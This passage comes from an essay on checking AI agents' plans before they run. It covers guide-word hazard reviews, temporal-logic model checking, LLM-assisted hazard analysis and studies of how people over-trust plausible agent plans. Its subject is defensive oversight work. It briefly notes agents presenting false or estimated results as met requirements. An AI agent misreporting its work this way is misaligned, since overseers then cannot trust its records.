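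The reviewer would have found the 02:10 problem more easily before the planner added `billing_batch` to the plan's list of programs. An unlisted program that connects to the old database cancels the plan's approval, but once `billing_batch` was listed, its connection no longer did so. Changes that fix one hazard therefore need their own review. Starting at 03:00 also gives the billing team about 23 hours to move `billing_batch` before its next run. If they don't move it in time, it could send invoices to old addresses.

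The restore hazard exists only because the structured plan tests its backup. The test is still worth the added hazard, because the loose version could delete the database with no working backup.

### What the review costs

Applying six guide words to each of twelve steps produces 72 questions. Assuming two minutes per question and $150 an hour for the reviewer's time, the review takes 144 minutes and costs $360. The risk assumed for the hold point was a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $2 million, which is an average loss of $2,000. The review therefore pays for itself if it prevents at least 18% of such losses. A three-person team would have to prevent 54%.

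Reviewers can leave out some questions. Safety Solutions' *How to Run an Efficient Procedural HAZOP Without Missing Real Risks*, a software vendor's article, advises teams to assume each error happens, because debating whether it could happen takes longer than working out its effects. It also advises them to skip combinations that make no sense or repeat an earlier question, as "step 7 after step 8" repeats "step 8 before step 7". If 20 of the 72 questions drop out, the review takes 104 minutes. Reviewers should be careful about which combinations they dismiss as meaningless, though. "Too little" can apply even to a switch if the application runs on several servers and the switch is changed on only some of them.

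Bridges and Clark also mention a version with two guide words. The reviewer asks only what happens if someone skips a step or does it wrong, which would take 24 questions, or 48 minutes, for this plan. But the reviewer has to think of the different ways to do a step wrong without being prompted.

Most AI plans don't merit even that, so a company could sort them first.

| Plan | Review | Reviewer's time |
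|---|---|---|
| Only reads data, or changes a copy that the company can discard | Automated checks | None |
| Changes live data and has a tested way back | Two guide words for each step that changes something | 16 minutes for four such steps |
| Has a step that nobody can undo, or directly affects people outside the company | Six guide words for every step | 144 minutes for 12 steps |

Fully reviewing 200 plans of 12 steps each would take 480 hours for each day's plans. If 160 of those plans fall in the top row, 35 in the middle and five at the bottom, the total is about 21 hours, which three reviewers could manage.

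The sorting should depend on the commands in a plan, not on how the planner describes it. A program can look for commands that delete, overwrite, send or pay, and put any plan with a command it doesn't recognize in the bottom row. Reading data can also do harm if the agent then shows it to the wrong person, so access to sensitive records should move a plan down the table.

### Checking one rule on every path

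Programs can do part of the review. The simplest ones find empty fields, forbidden verbs and preconditions that no earlier step satisfies. Rules about the order of events need temporal logic, the notation that ContrAgent uses. The most common version for plans is linear temporal logic (LTL), in which G means "always", F means "at some point", X means "at the next step" and U means "until".

The rule that the agent must not delete the old database until it has verified the copy looks like this:

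```
(NOT delete_old) W copy_verified
```

The rule uses W, the weak "until", because U would require verification to happen eventually. Every run that stopped safely at Exit A before the comparison passed would then count as a violation.

A model checker is a program that tests whether a rule holds on every path through a system. For this rule, it needs to track only the current step and whether the comparison has passed. It starts at step 1 with "not passed", follows every branch, and records each combination it reaches. If two paths reach the same step with the same comparison status, they can continue in the same ways, so the checker explores what follows only once. The plan breaks the rule if the checker can reach step 12 with "not passed".

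Suppose the planner removes the comparison from step 7's preconditions and adds a branch for restarting after a crash, which goes straight from step 5 to step 7.

| Path | Has the comparison passed when deletion starts? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 12 | Yes | Obeys the rule |
| Steps 1 to 4, then Exit A | The plan never reaches the deletion. | Obeys the rule |
| Steps 1 to 6, then Exit A | The plan never reaches the deletion. | Obeys the rule |
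| Steps 1 to 5, then 7 to 12 | No | **Breaks the rule** |

The checker prints the last path as a counterexample, so the reviewer gets the exact sequence that leads to the problem. That sequence is easier to act on than a warning that the plan may be unsafe.

The rule itself may be too weak. If a later branch empties `customers_new` and copies the records again, the comparison has still passed once, so the rule permits deletion even if the second copy is bad. A stricter rule makes each new copy start the wait again:

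```
G (copy_started → ((NOT delete_old) W copy_verified))
```

Here `copy_verified` has to mean the moment a comparison passes. The plan needs both rules because the stricter one alone would allow the agent to delete the database without starting a copy.

Such checks can be fast. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes a tool called AgentProof that checks the fixed workflows of AI agents. In a set of 18 workflows, 55% failed a rule about human approval. The tool checked workflows of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. However, the verified systems in the survey that plan their own actions handled only about 5 to 30 actions. The database plan fits within that range, but a long software project might not.

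### Errors in translation

Before a model checker can test a written plan against a rule, someone has to translate both into a formal language, and companies would like a language model to do it. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simplified version of PlanBench, a set of planning problems with known answers. The language model turned each plan into a Kripke structure, a map of possible states and the moves between them, and wrote a linear temporal logic (LTL) formula requiring the plan to reach its goal. The model checker NuSMV then checked whether the plan was valid.

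| Model | Method | Accuracy | Unusable translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Translation and model checker | 52.1% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 | Translation and model checker | 95.9% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | Model judges the plan directly | 80.4% | None |
| GPT-5 | Model judges the plan directly | 99.6% | None |

The accuracy figures leave out unusable translations, and counting those as failures lowers GPT-5's accuracy with the model checker to about 89%. Both models, now old, did better when they judged the plan themselves. A formal check is still useful because a person can inspect the formula and repeat the test, but it guarantees nothing about the original plan if the translation is wrong. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. They also tested only whether plans reached their goals, and a database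 plan could do that while deleting the only backup.

One precaution is to have separate models translate the plan and the rule, so that they are less likely to share a misunderstanding. *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) did this for farm robots. One instance of Claude Sonnet 4 turned a plain-English request into a mission, and another turned the same request into an LTL formula. The two instances shared only their task counts. A program generated example runs that satisfied the formula, and GPT-5 judged whether those runs matched the request. The model checker SPIN then checked every path of the mission against the formula.

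The system attempted 14 missions five times each. Eleven succeeded every time, one succeeded four times, and two succeeded only twice, for 63 successes in 70 attempts. The system detected 16 conflicts and recovered from 10 of them. One mission with many branches succeeded all five times when the request gave exact values, but only twice when the wording was vaguer.

Mismatched parentheses in the formulas caused many of the retries, and the models corrected all of these errors. Ambiguous requests were harder. "Take 2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other" could mean two readings at each tree, one at each, or two between them. GPT-5 rejected the first interpretation, and the model that wrote the formula corrected it.

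A more serious error went undetected when one farmer asked for a 300-foot row of seeds in a field of about 285 by 275 feet. The models had the field's dimensions, but the mission passed in all five attempts because the order of actions was correct and no formula required the robot to stay inside the field.

Dantas and colleagues report that on a benchmark called Planetarium, GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL, the planning language, 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best model with special training reached 34.2%. Newer models may do much better, but if a model mistranslates a safety rule, the checker can still approve an unsafe plan.

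A planner can avoid one of the two translations by writing its plan in a formal language from the start. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the planner uses a small programming language with explicit steps and branches. Before the agent acts, a verifier checks that each tool gets valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path follows the company's policy. In the paper's example, the verifier rejects a plan to cancel an airline booking because the plan checks that the customer booked within the past 24 hours but doesn't check whether the customer has already flown.

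With GPT-5.4 mini as the planner, 65 of 68 plans passed the check within eight retries when the planner could reuse smaller plans that had already passed. Without that reuse, 38 of 60 passed. But checking plans alone did little to keep agents within the rules. Over 50 airline tasks, violations fell from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4 mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. They reached zero only when a monitor also blocked forbidden actions during execution.

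The policy rules still came from ordinary text. A language model drafted them and people checked them, which took a few hours for each of three benchmarks. He and colleagues still had to correct some rules and add missing ones while auditing their results. The verifier also relies on each tool doing what its description promises. If the deletion program's description doesn't mention backups, the verifier can't detect that the program removes them.

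### Having a model search for hazards

A language model can also act as the reviewer and propose hazards. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, which reviews a command to a robot before it becomes a plan. For each of three levels (the task, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving), a model considers physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards, which makes 12 combinations. A consequential hazard is one the robot leaves behind, such as an object that someone might trip over.

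Fixed rules then turn the model's answers into one of three decisions. SafeGate rejects a command with a severe hazard that nobody can prevent. It defers to a person if important information is missing or it has no prepared safeguards for a hazard. Otherwise, it authorizes the command and attaches conditions that a program checks against the robot's plan.

| System | Safe commands authorized | Unsafe commands authorized | Ambiguous commands deferred |
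|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate, using GPT-4o | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o with a single prompt | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| SELP, which checks fixed constraints | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard, which checks fixed constraints | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer |

The benchmark had 230 commands, 100 of them unsafe. SafeGate authorized none of the unsafe ones, which is a strong result, although the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. GPT-4o alone did equally well on unsafe commands, so SafeGate's structure helped mainly by letting more safe work through. SafeGate was much worse at asking for help, deciding more than 70% of ambiguous commands by itself, whereas GPT-4o with a single prompt deferred on nearly all of them. That weakness would matter in a review of a database plan, where "we don't know what else uses this database" should stop the plan.

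*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that goes further in forcing the model to consider every case. The tool uses Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe commands and interactions as well as broken parts. STPA considers four ways an action can be unsafe: nobody takes it, someone takes it when it is dangerous, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. The tool creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and type of error, and the model must fill each slot with a hazard or explain why none applies.

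This prevents a model from skipping a type of error unnoticed, but a full table can still be a poor analysis. Tetteh and colleagues ran five models on an automatic braking system, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183, although both filled every slot. The counts could differ this much partly because the model identifies the controllers and actions before the tool draws up the table. If a model overlooks an action, its table is smaller and it can still fill every slot.

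A filled slot may also contain nothing useful. Eight of DeepSeek V3's answers were cut off, and the tool recorded them as "not applicable". A reviewer could find this in the log, but would miss it by looking only for empty cells. Tetteh and colleagues did not have safety engineers analyze the same systems for comparison, so nobody knows how many real hazards either model missed.

Other work has measured how many of a model's proposals are right. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, asked GPT-4o for 50 unsafe actions involving an aircraft's wheel brakes. People familiar with STPA judged 39 correct and useful, six correct but useless and five wrong. Two earlier studies that the paper cites found that about half or fewer of such outputs were correct. The judges may have been generous, because in a second set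 of 50 outputs, which described how accidents could happen, they rated 49 useful, including 22 tied to hazards from unrelated systems, such as a satellite that couldn't collect data.

These figures show how much of a model's list is worth reading, but not how much is missing from it. The lists also grow quickly. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a system with 20 actions can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 accident scenarios. A model could draft answers to all 72 questions about the database plan in minutes, but someone would still have to read them. If each answer takes 30 seconds to read, the review would take 36 minutes instead of 144. The reviewer should write down the worst hazards before reading the draft, because people are less likely to add to a table that already looks complete.

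### What no format exposes

Guide words are broader than fixed rules, but a reviewer using them can still miss hazards nobody thought to ask about. All six cover only departures from the plan. Suppose a court has ordered the company to preserve its original customer records for a lawsuit. The agent could then break the law by carrying out all 12 steps perfectly. To catch this, a reviewer would need another prompt, such as "Who could object if this goes exactly as planned?"

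The plan may also rest on a false claim. Step 1 lists the programs that used `customers_old` in the past 30 days. A program that prepares the quarterly tax report last connected 80 days ago, so it isn't in the log for that period. The planner claims that only two programs use the database, and a reviewer who checks the log will find that it supports this claim. The model checker will treat the claim as true on every path. Looking back a full year would reveal the tax report program, but only someone who knows about quarterly reports is likely to suggest it.

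Finally, a step can set off an action that nobody listed. Suppose the new database automatically sends a welcome email to each customer added to it. Step 3 adds 2,013,406 customers, so it would send that many emails. "Something else done" comes closest to this hazard, but it covers the agent replacing the copy with another action, and here the copy itself triggers the emails. The trial run wouldn't reveal this hazard either, because the company had blocked email from the trial server to protect its customers.

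## Experiments on people reviewing agents' plans and records

A full guide-word review of the database plan takes more than two hours, which is worthwhile only if the reviewer finds the hazards. The closest evidence on whether reviewers do comes from four recent studies of how well people notice ordinary mistakes in an agent's work. In one study, people saw the plan before the agent acted. In another, they saw it together with the finished result, and in the other two, they mostly judged a record of completed work. The timing matters because reviewers can prevent the harm a plan would cause only if they see it before the agent acts.

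### Trust in plausible plans

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. The agent, which ran on GPT-3.5, wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were sound and three had faults. Some people could edit the plan beforehand, some could check and correct each action during the run, some could do both, and the rest could only watch.

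People said whether they trusted each plan to give the right outcome. The table shows how the 63 people who could only watch answered for the three faulty plans.

| Task with a faulty plan | People who distrusted the plan | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 11% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 21% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 10% | 44% |

People's trust in a plan had little to do with whether it would work. He et al. counted everyone who trusted a faulty plan as mistaken, but trusting the credit card plan was reasonable because it usually worked. The currency plan failed every time, yet 89% of people trusted it. This is the clearest sign of overreliance (accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong).

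Nuclear procedure writers would have recognized the fault in the currency plan, which put two transactions in one step. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped one transaction. A tutorial had explained this limit, and people who could edit plans had a button for splitting a step in two, but only 10% to 13% of them got a correct result. A program that checks for steps with two actions could have caught the fault before anyone read the plan.

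Editing also damaged good plans. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. The three sound plans started with the top quality score of 5 and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. In the alarm-setting task, the success rate was 89% to 95% without editing and 75% to 82% with it. This is a reason for reviewers to have the planner fix any faults they report, instead of rewriting the plan themselves, and for the plan to be checked again afterward.

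Checking actions during the run helped when the agent didn't follow a sound plan. In the travel task, the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. The success rate was 3% to 6% when people couldn't correct the agent and 22% to 23% when they could, so most people still let a wrong itinerary through. Across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement reliably improved the results. Both added to people's workload and lowered their confidence.

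The participants were online recruits who earned a bonus of only £0.05 for each good plan or correct result. Trained engineers might do better. One participant left most of the plans alone because "they looked fine". Those plans came from GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and a newer model may write faulty plans that are even more convincing.

### Questions about assumptions

A company could try to make reviewers check more carefully by asking them questions. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with 214 people, who judged AI output for five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article or improving the minutes of a meeting. People saw the AI's plan and finished draft for each task. Three of the plans had a planted fault, either a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps. The matching drafts contained the same faults, so people could catch them in either place.

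One group chose at least one step of the AI's work and stated the assumptions behind that step. Another group picked the most important step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then wrote feedback on the work, and the researchers compared this feedback with the planted faults.

People who answered questions about assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered "what if" questions accepted it most often. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). But no group differed reliably from the people who answered no questions, so it is unclear whether either kind of question is better than none.

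An appendix to the paper seems to contradict even the ranking. It gives estimates of how often each group judged the work correctly, adjusted for differences between tasks and between people. In these estimates, the group with assumption questions is the least accurate of the four instead of the most.

The most likely explanation is that the adjusted analysis counted wrong judgments as right ones. The four groups rank in exactly the reverse order of the main results. People also did worse on faulty plans in the main results but better on them in the appendix. Ghosh and colleagues interpret the low figure for assumption questions as fewer incorrect judgments, which makes sense only if the figure measures errors. They don't mention a reversal, so this is an inference. The table shows what a reversal would mean for the results.

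| Questions | Adjusted accuracy as published | Accuracy if the coding was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| About assumptions | 33% | 67% |
| Both kinds | 42% | 58% |
| None | 52% | 48% |
| "What if" | 58% | 42% |

The right-hand column agrees with the main results. If it is correct, assumption questions look better than no questions. One test in the appendix shows a clear difference between those two groups (p = 0.002), but a stricter one does not (p = 0.33). If the published column is correct, the questions made people worse at judging the work. Someone would have to recheck the data to settle which column is correct.

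The two kinds of question also differed in how much help they gave. GPT-4o wrote a separate assumption question for each step, with possible answers to choose from, while the "what if" questions followed a fixed template. The suggested answers may have pointed people toward the fault.

"What if" questions resemble guide words, so their poor results are a mild reason for caution in hazard reviews. However, people in the experiment considered only one step, which they chose themselves, while a guide-word reviewer goes through every step. The assumption questions are closer to the line "What does it assume?" in the basis for deleting `customers_old`. A review form could hide the planner's answer to that question until the reviewer has written one. A reviewer who wrote "nothing else uses this database" could then check that specific claim against the connection log.

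People rated both kinds of question together as the most helpful, but the combination didn't reliably reduce their mistakes. A company therefore can't choose a review format just by asking reviewers which one they like.

The experiment may also have tested proofreading more than plan review. In separate interviews with 12 people, five concentrated on the draft and only four started with the plan. Someone reviewing the database plan has no finished result to look at.

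### Records of finished work

Reviewers can use a record of what an agent has already done to prevent its next step. At the hold point before the deletion, for example, the database owner relies on a record of the earlier steps.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each. The studies used Magentic-UI, whose agent works in a web browser and keeps a detailed record of its actions. In the first study, people could watch the agent and step in as it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 results were wrong, six of them because the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them ended up with the right answer.

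People found the record long and repetitive, so the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand for the next study. In that study, people had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct after it had finished. They could still open the full record.

| Summary | What it shows | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
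| Citation | A short explanation with links to the evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | What must be true for the answer to be right, and what the agent assumed | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Reviewers caught the most wrong answers with the specification (15 out of 23, compared with 12 and 9 for the other formats), but it took the longest. Each format had its own set of tasks, so the specification's lead could be due to errors that were easier to catch. The numbers are also small.

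People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and one wrote that its steps "seem logical". The participants who trusted the currency plan may have made the same mistake before the agent ran it. A flowchart may make this mistake more likely by drawing attention to the order of the steps rather than to what happened inside each one.

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new people used both this interface and the ordinary record, with about five minutes for each task. They judged correctly 77% of the time with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary record, a difference of two judgments out of 48.

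The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with both the new interface and the ordinary record. The whole improvement therefore came from two correct answers that people had rejected when using the ordinary record. When people caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary record, though with so few people the difference could be chance. When they missed one, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the new interface and 3.6 with the ordinary record.

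The interface may have caused some of that misplaced confidence, because it put a green check mark beside every requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false. A structured plan could mislead people in the same way, since a column of preconditions marked "passed" looks reassuring whoever filled it in. The release request for the deletion avoids this by taking its evidence from systems the agent can't alter.

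### When a workflow graph helps

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, got a better result by turning the record of a finished run into a workflow graph, in which each box is an operation and each line shows where its data goes next. Clicking a box opens its settings, inputs and outputs. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed some runs with only a chat window, which contained the request, the completed steps and the result. They reviewed other runs with the graph as well. They judged correctly in 7 of 23 sessions without the graph (30%) and 15 of 23 with it (65%).

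| Error in the run | Caught with chat only | Caught with chat and graph |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of articles went to each other's destinations. | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Nothing wrote the non-fiction books to their own sheet. | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the list of existing reviews but didn't use it to remove duplicates. | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent accepted an invented place as a location in Europe. | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

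The graph helped most when the error changed its shape. One participant noticed that it had branches for two sheets instead of three. The graph looked the same with the invented place name as it would have with a real one. With the duplicate reviews, a line was missing between two boxes, but most people overlooked it.

In the two sessions where people looked only at the graph, they judged wrongly. When people had the graph and also compared sources, for example by checking the request against the output, they were right in 11 of 13 sessions. Without the graph, people who compared sources were right in 6 of 10 sessions, and those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10. People chose their own way of checking, so those who compared sources may have been more careful to begin with.

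Every run in the experiment contained an error, so the results say nothing about false alarms.

The success of this graph is compatible with the poor result for flowcharts because the two studies made different comparisons. Wu and colleagues compared their graph with a chat window that gave little information about how the agent had worked. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared their flowchart with two other summaries, and all participants could open the full record. A diagram can be much better than a bare result and still be worse than a list of requirements. The kind of error also matters, because a missing branch is easy to see in a diagram, while an estimated price is inside a box that looks like all the others.

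In the database plan, a graph would help a reviewer spot a path that goes straight from the row count to the switch, skipping the full comparison. It wouldn't reveal that the comparison program shares conversion code with the agent. To catch that, the reviewer needs an explicit requirement that the two share no code, and a way to check it.

### The missing experiment

These studies tested whether people notice mistakes such as a wrong price or a missing paragraph. Participants were not asked to look for ways a plan could cause harm, and none of the studies compared a loose plan with one in a required format. The 39% rejection rate for plans in Claude Code doesn't supply this missing evidence. No published experiment appears to have given reviewers the same procedure in two formats and counted the hazards they found, in AI or in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

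The closest experiment comes from software safety research. In *An Experimental Comparison of System Diagrams and Textual Use Cases*, Stålhane and Sindre (2014) had non-experts look for hazards in a simple control system using either system diagrams or textual use cases, which describe in words how people and a system interact. Diagrams were better for finding hazards related to peripheral equipment, but text was as good or better for all other kinds. Stålhane and Sindre suggest that how information is presented can steer people toward some hazards and away from others.

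In the database plan, `billing_batch` is comparable to peripheral equipment. A list of steps leaves it out unless the planner thinks of it, but a diagram of everything that connects to `customers_old`, drawn from a year of connection logs, would include it. A reviewer could use both the list and the diagram.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2016) compared STPA with two older hazard analysis methods. It varied the method people used, but a test of plan formats has to vary the plan and keep the method the same.

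Here is one way to run such a test.

| Part | Design |
|---|---|
| Plans | Eight plans for realistic jobs. Six contain four planted hazards each, and two contain none that the experimenters know of. |
| Formats | Each plan exists as a loose list and in the required format. |
| Reviewers | 40 engineers, all trained to use the same six guide words. |
| Assignment | Each engineer reviews every plan once, four in each format. Three of the four have planted hazards. |
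| Evidence | The same logs, configuration files and system diagram accompany both versions. |
| Time | 30 minutes per plan. Software records when the reviewer reports each hazard. |
| Scoring | Experts count the planted hazards found and the false alarms, without knowing which format the reviewer had. |

Both versions of a plan must contain the same hazards. A required format might prompt the planner to add a backup test, which would make the plan safer but wouldn't show that anyone had become better at reviewing it. The backup test would therefore have to be in both versions or in neither. The experts also need a rule for real hazards that nobody planted, or they will count it as a false alarm when a reviewer finds one.

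A structured plan usually contains more facts than a loose one, so reviewers might find more hazards in it because of the extra facts rather than the layout. An experiment could test this by adding a third version that presents the structured plan's facts in ordinary paragraphs. If reviewers found as many hazards in that version as in the structured one, a company could ask its planner for more detail instead of a structured layout. Testing the third version would require more plans or more reviewers.

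With 40 engineers, each format gets 40 × 3 × 4, or 480, chances to find a planted hazard. If reviewers find about half of them, the margin of error on the difference between the formats is about 6 percentage points. The real margin would be somewhat larger, because a tired reviewer may miss several hazards in the same plan. The same calculation for the flowchart and the specification, with 23 chances each, gives a margin of about 29 points, wider than the 26-point gap between them. At $150 an hour, four hours from each engineer would cost $24,000.

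Thirty minutes is too short to apply six guide words to every step of a long plan, so reviewers would have to choose where to look, as they would if other plans were waiting. The recorded times would also show how many hazards they had found after ten minutes. A smaller group could work without a time limit. If reviewers in that group did equally well whichever format they used, the required format would save time but wouldn't reveal hazards that a patient reviewer would miss.

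One of the four hazards in each plan should be irreversible, such as deleting the only good copy of the data, and the experimenters should report the results for that hazard separately. Reviewers should also state whether they would approve each plan and how sure they are. Some reviewers will miss hazards in either format, and the structured version could do harm if it makes them more confident in the plans they wrongly approve.
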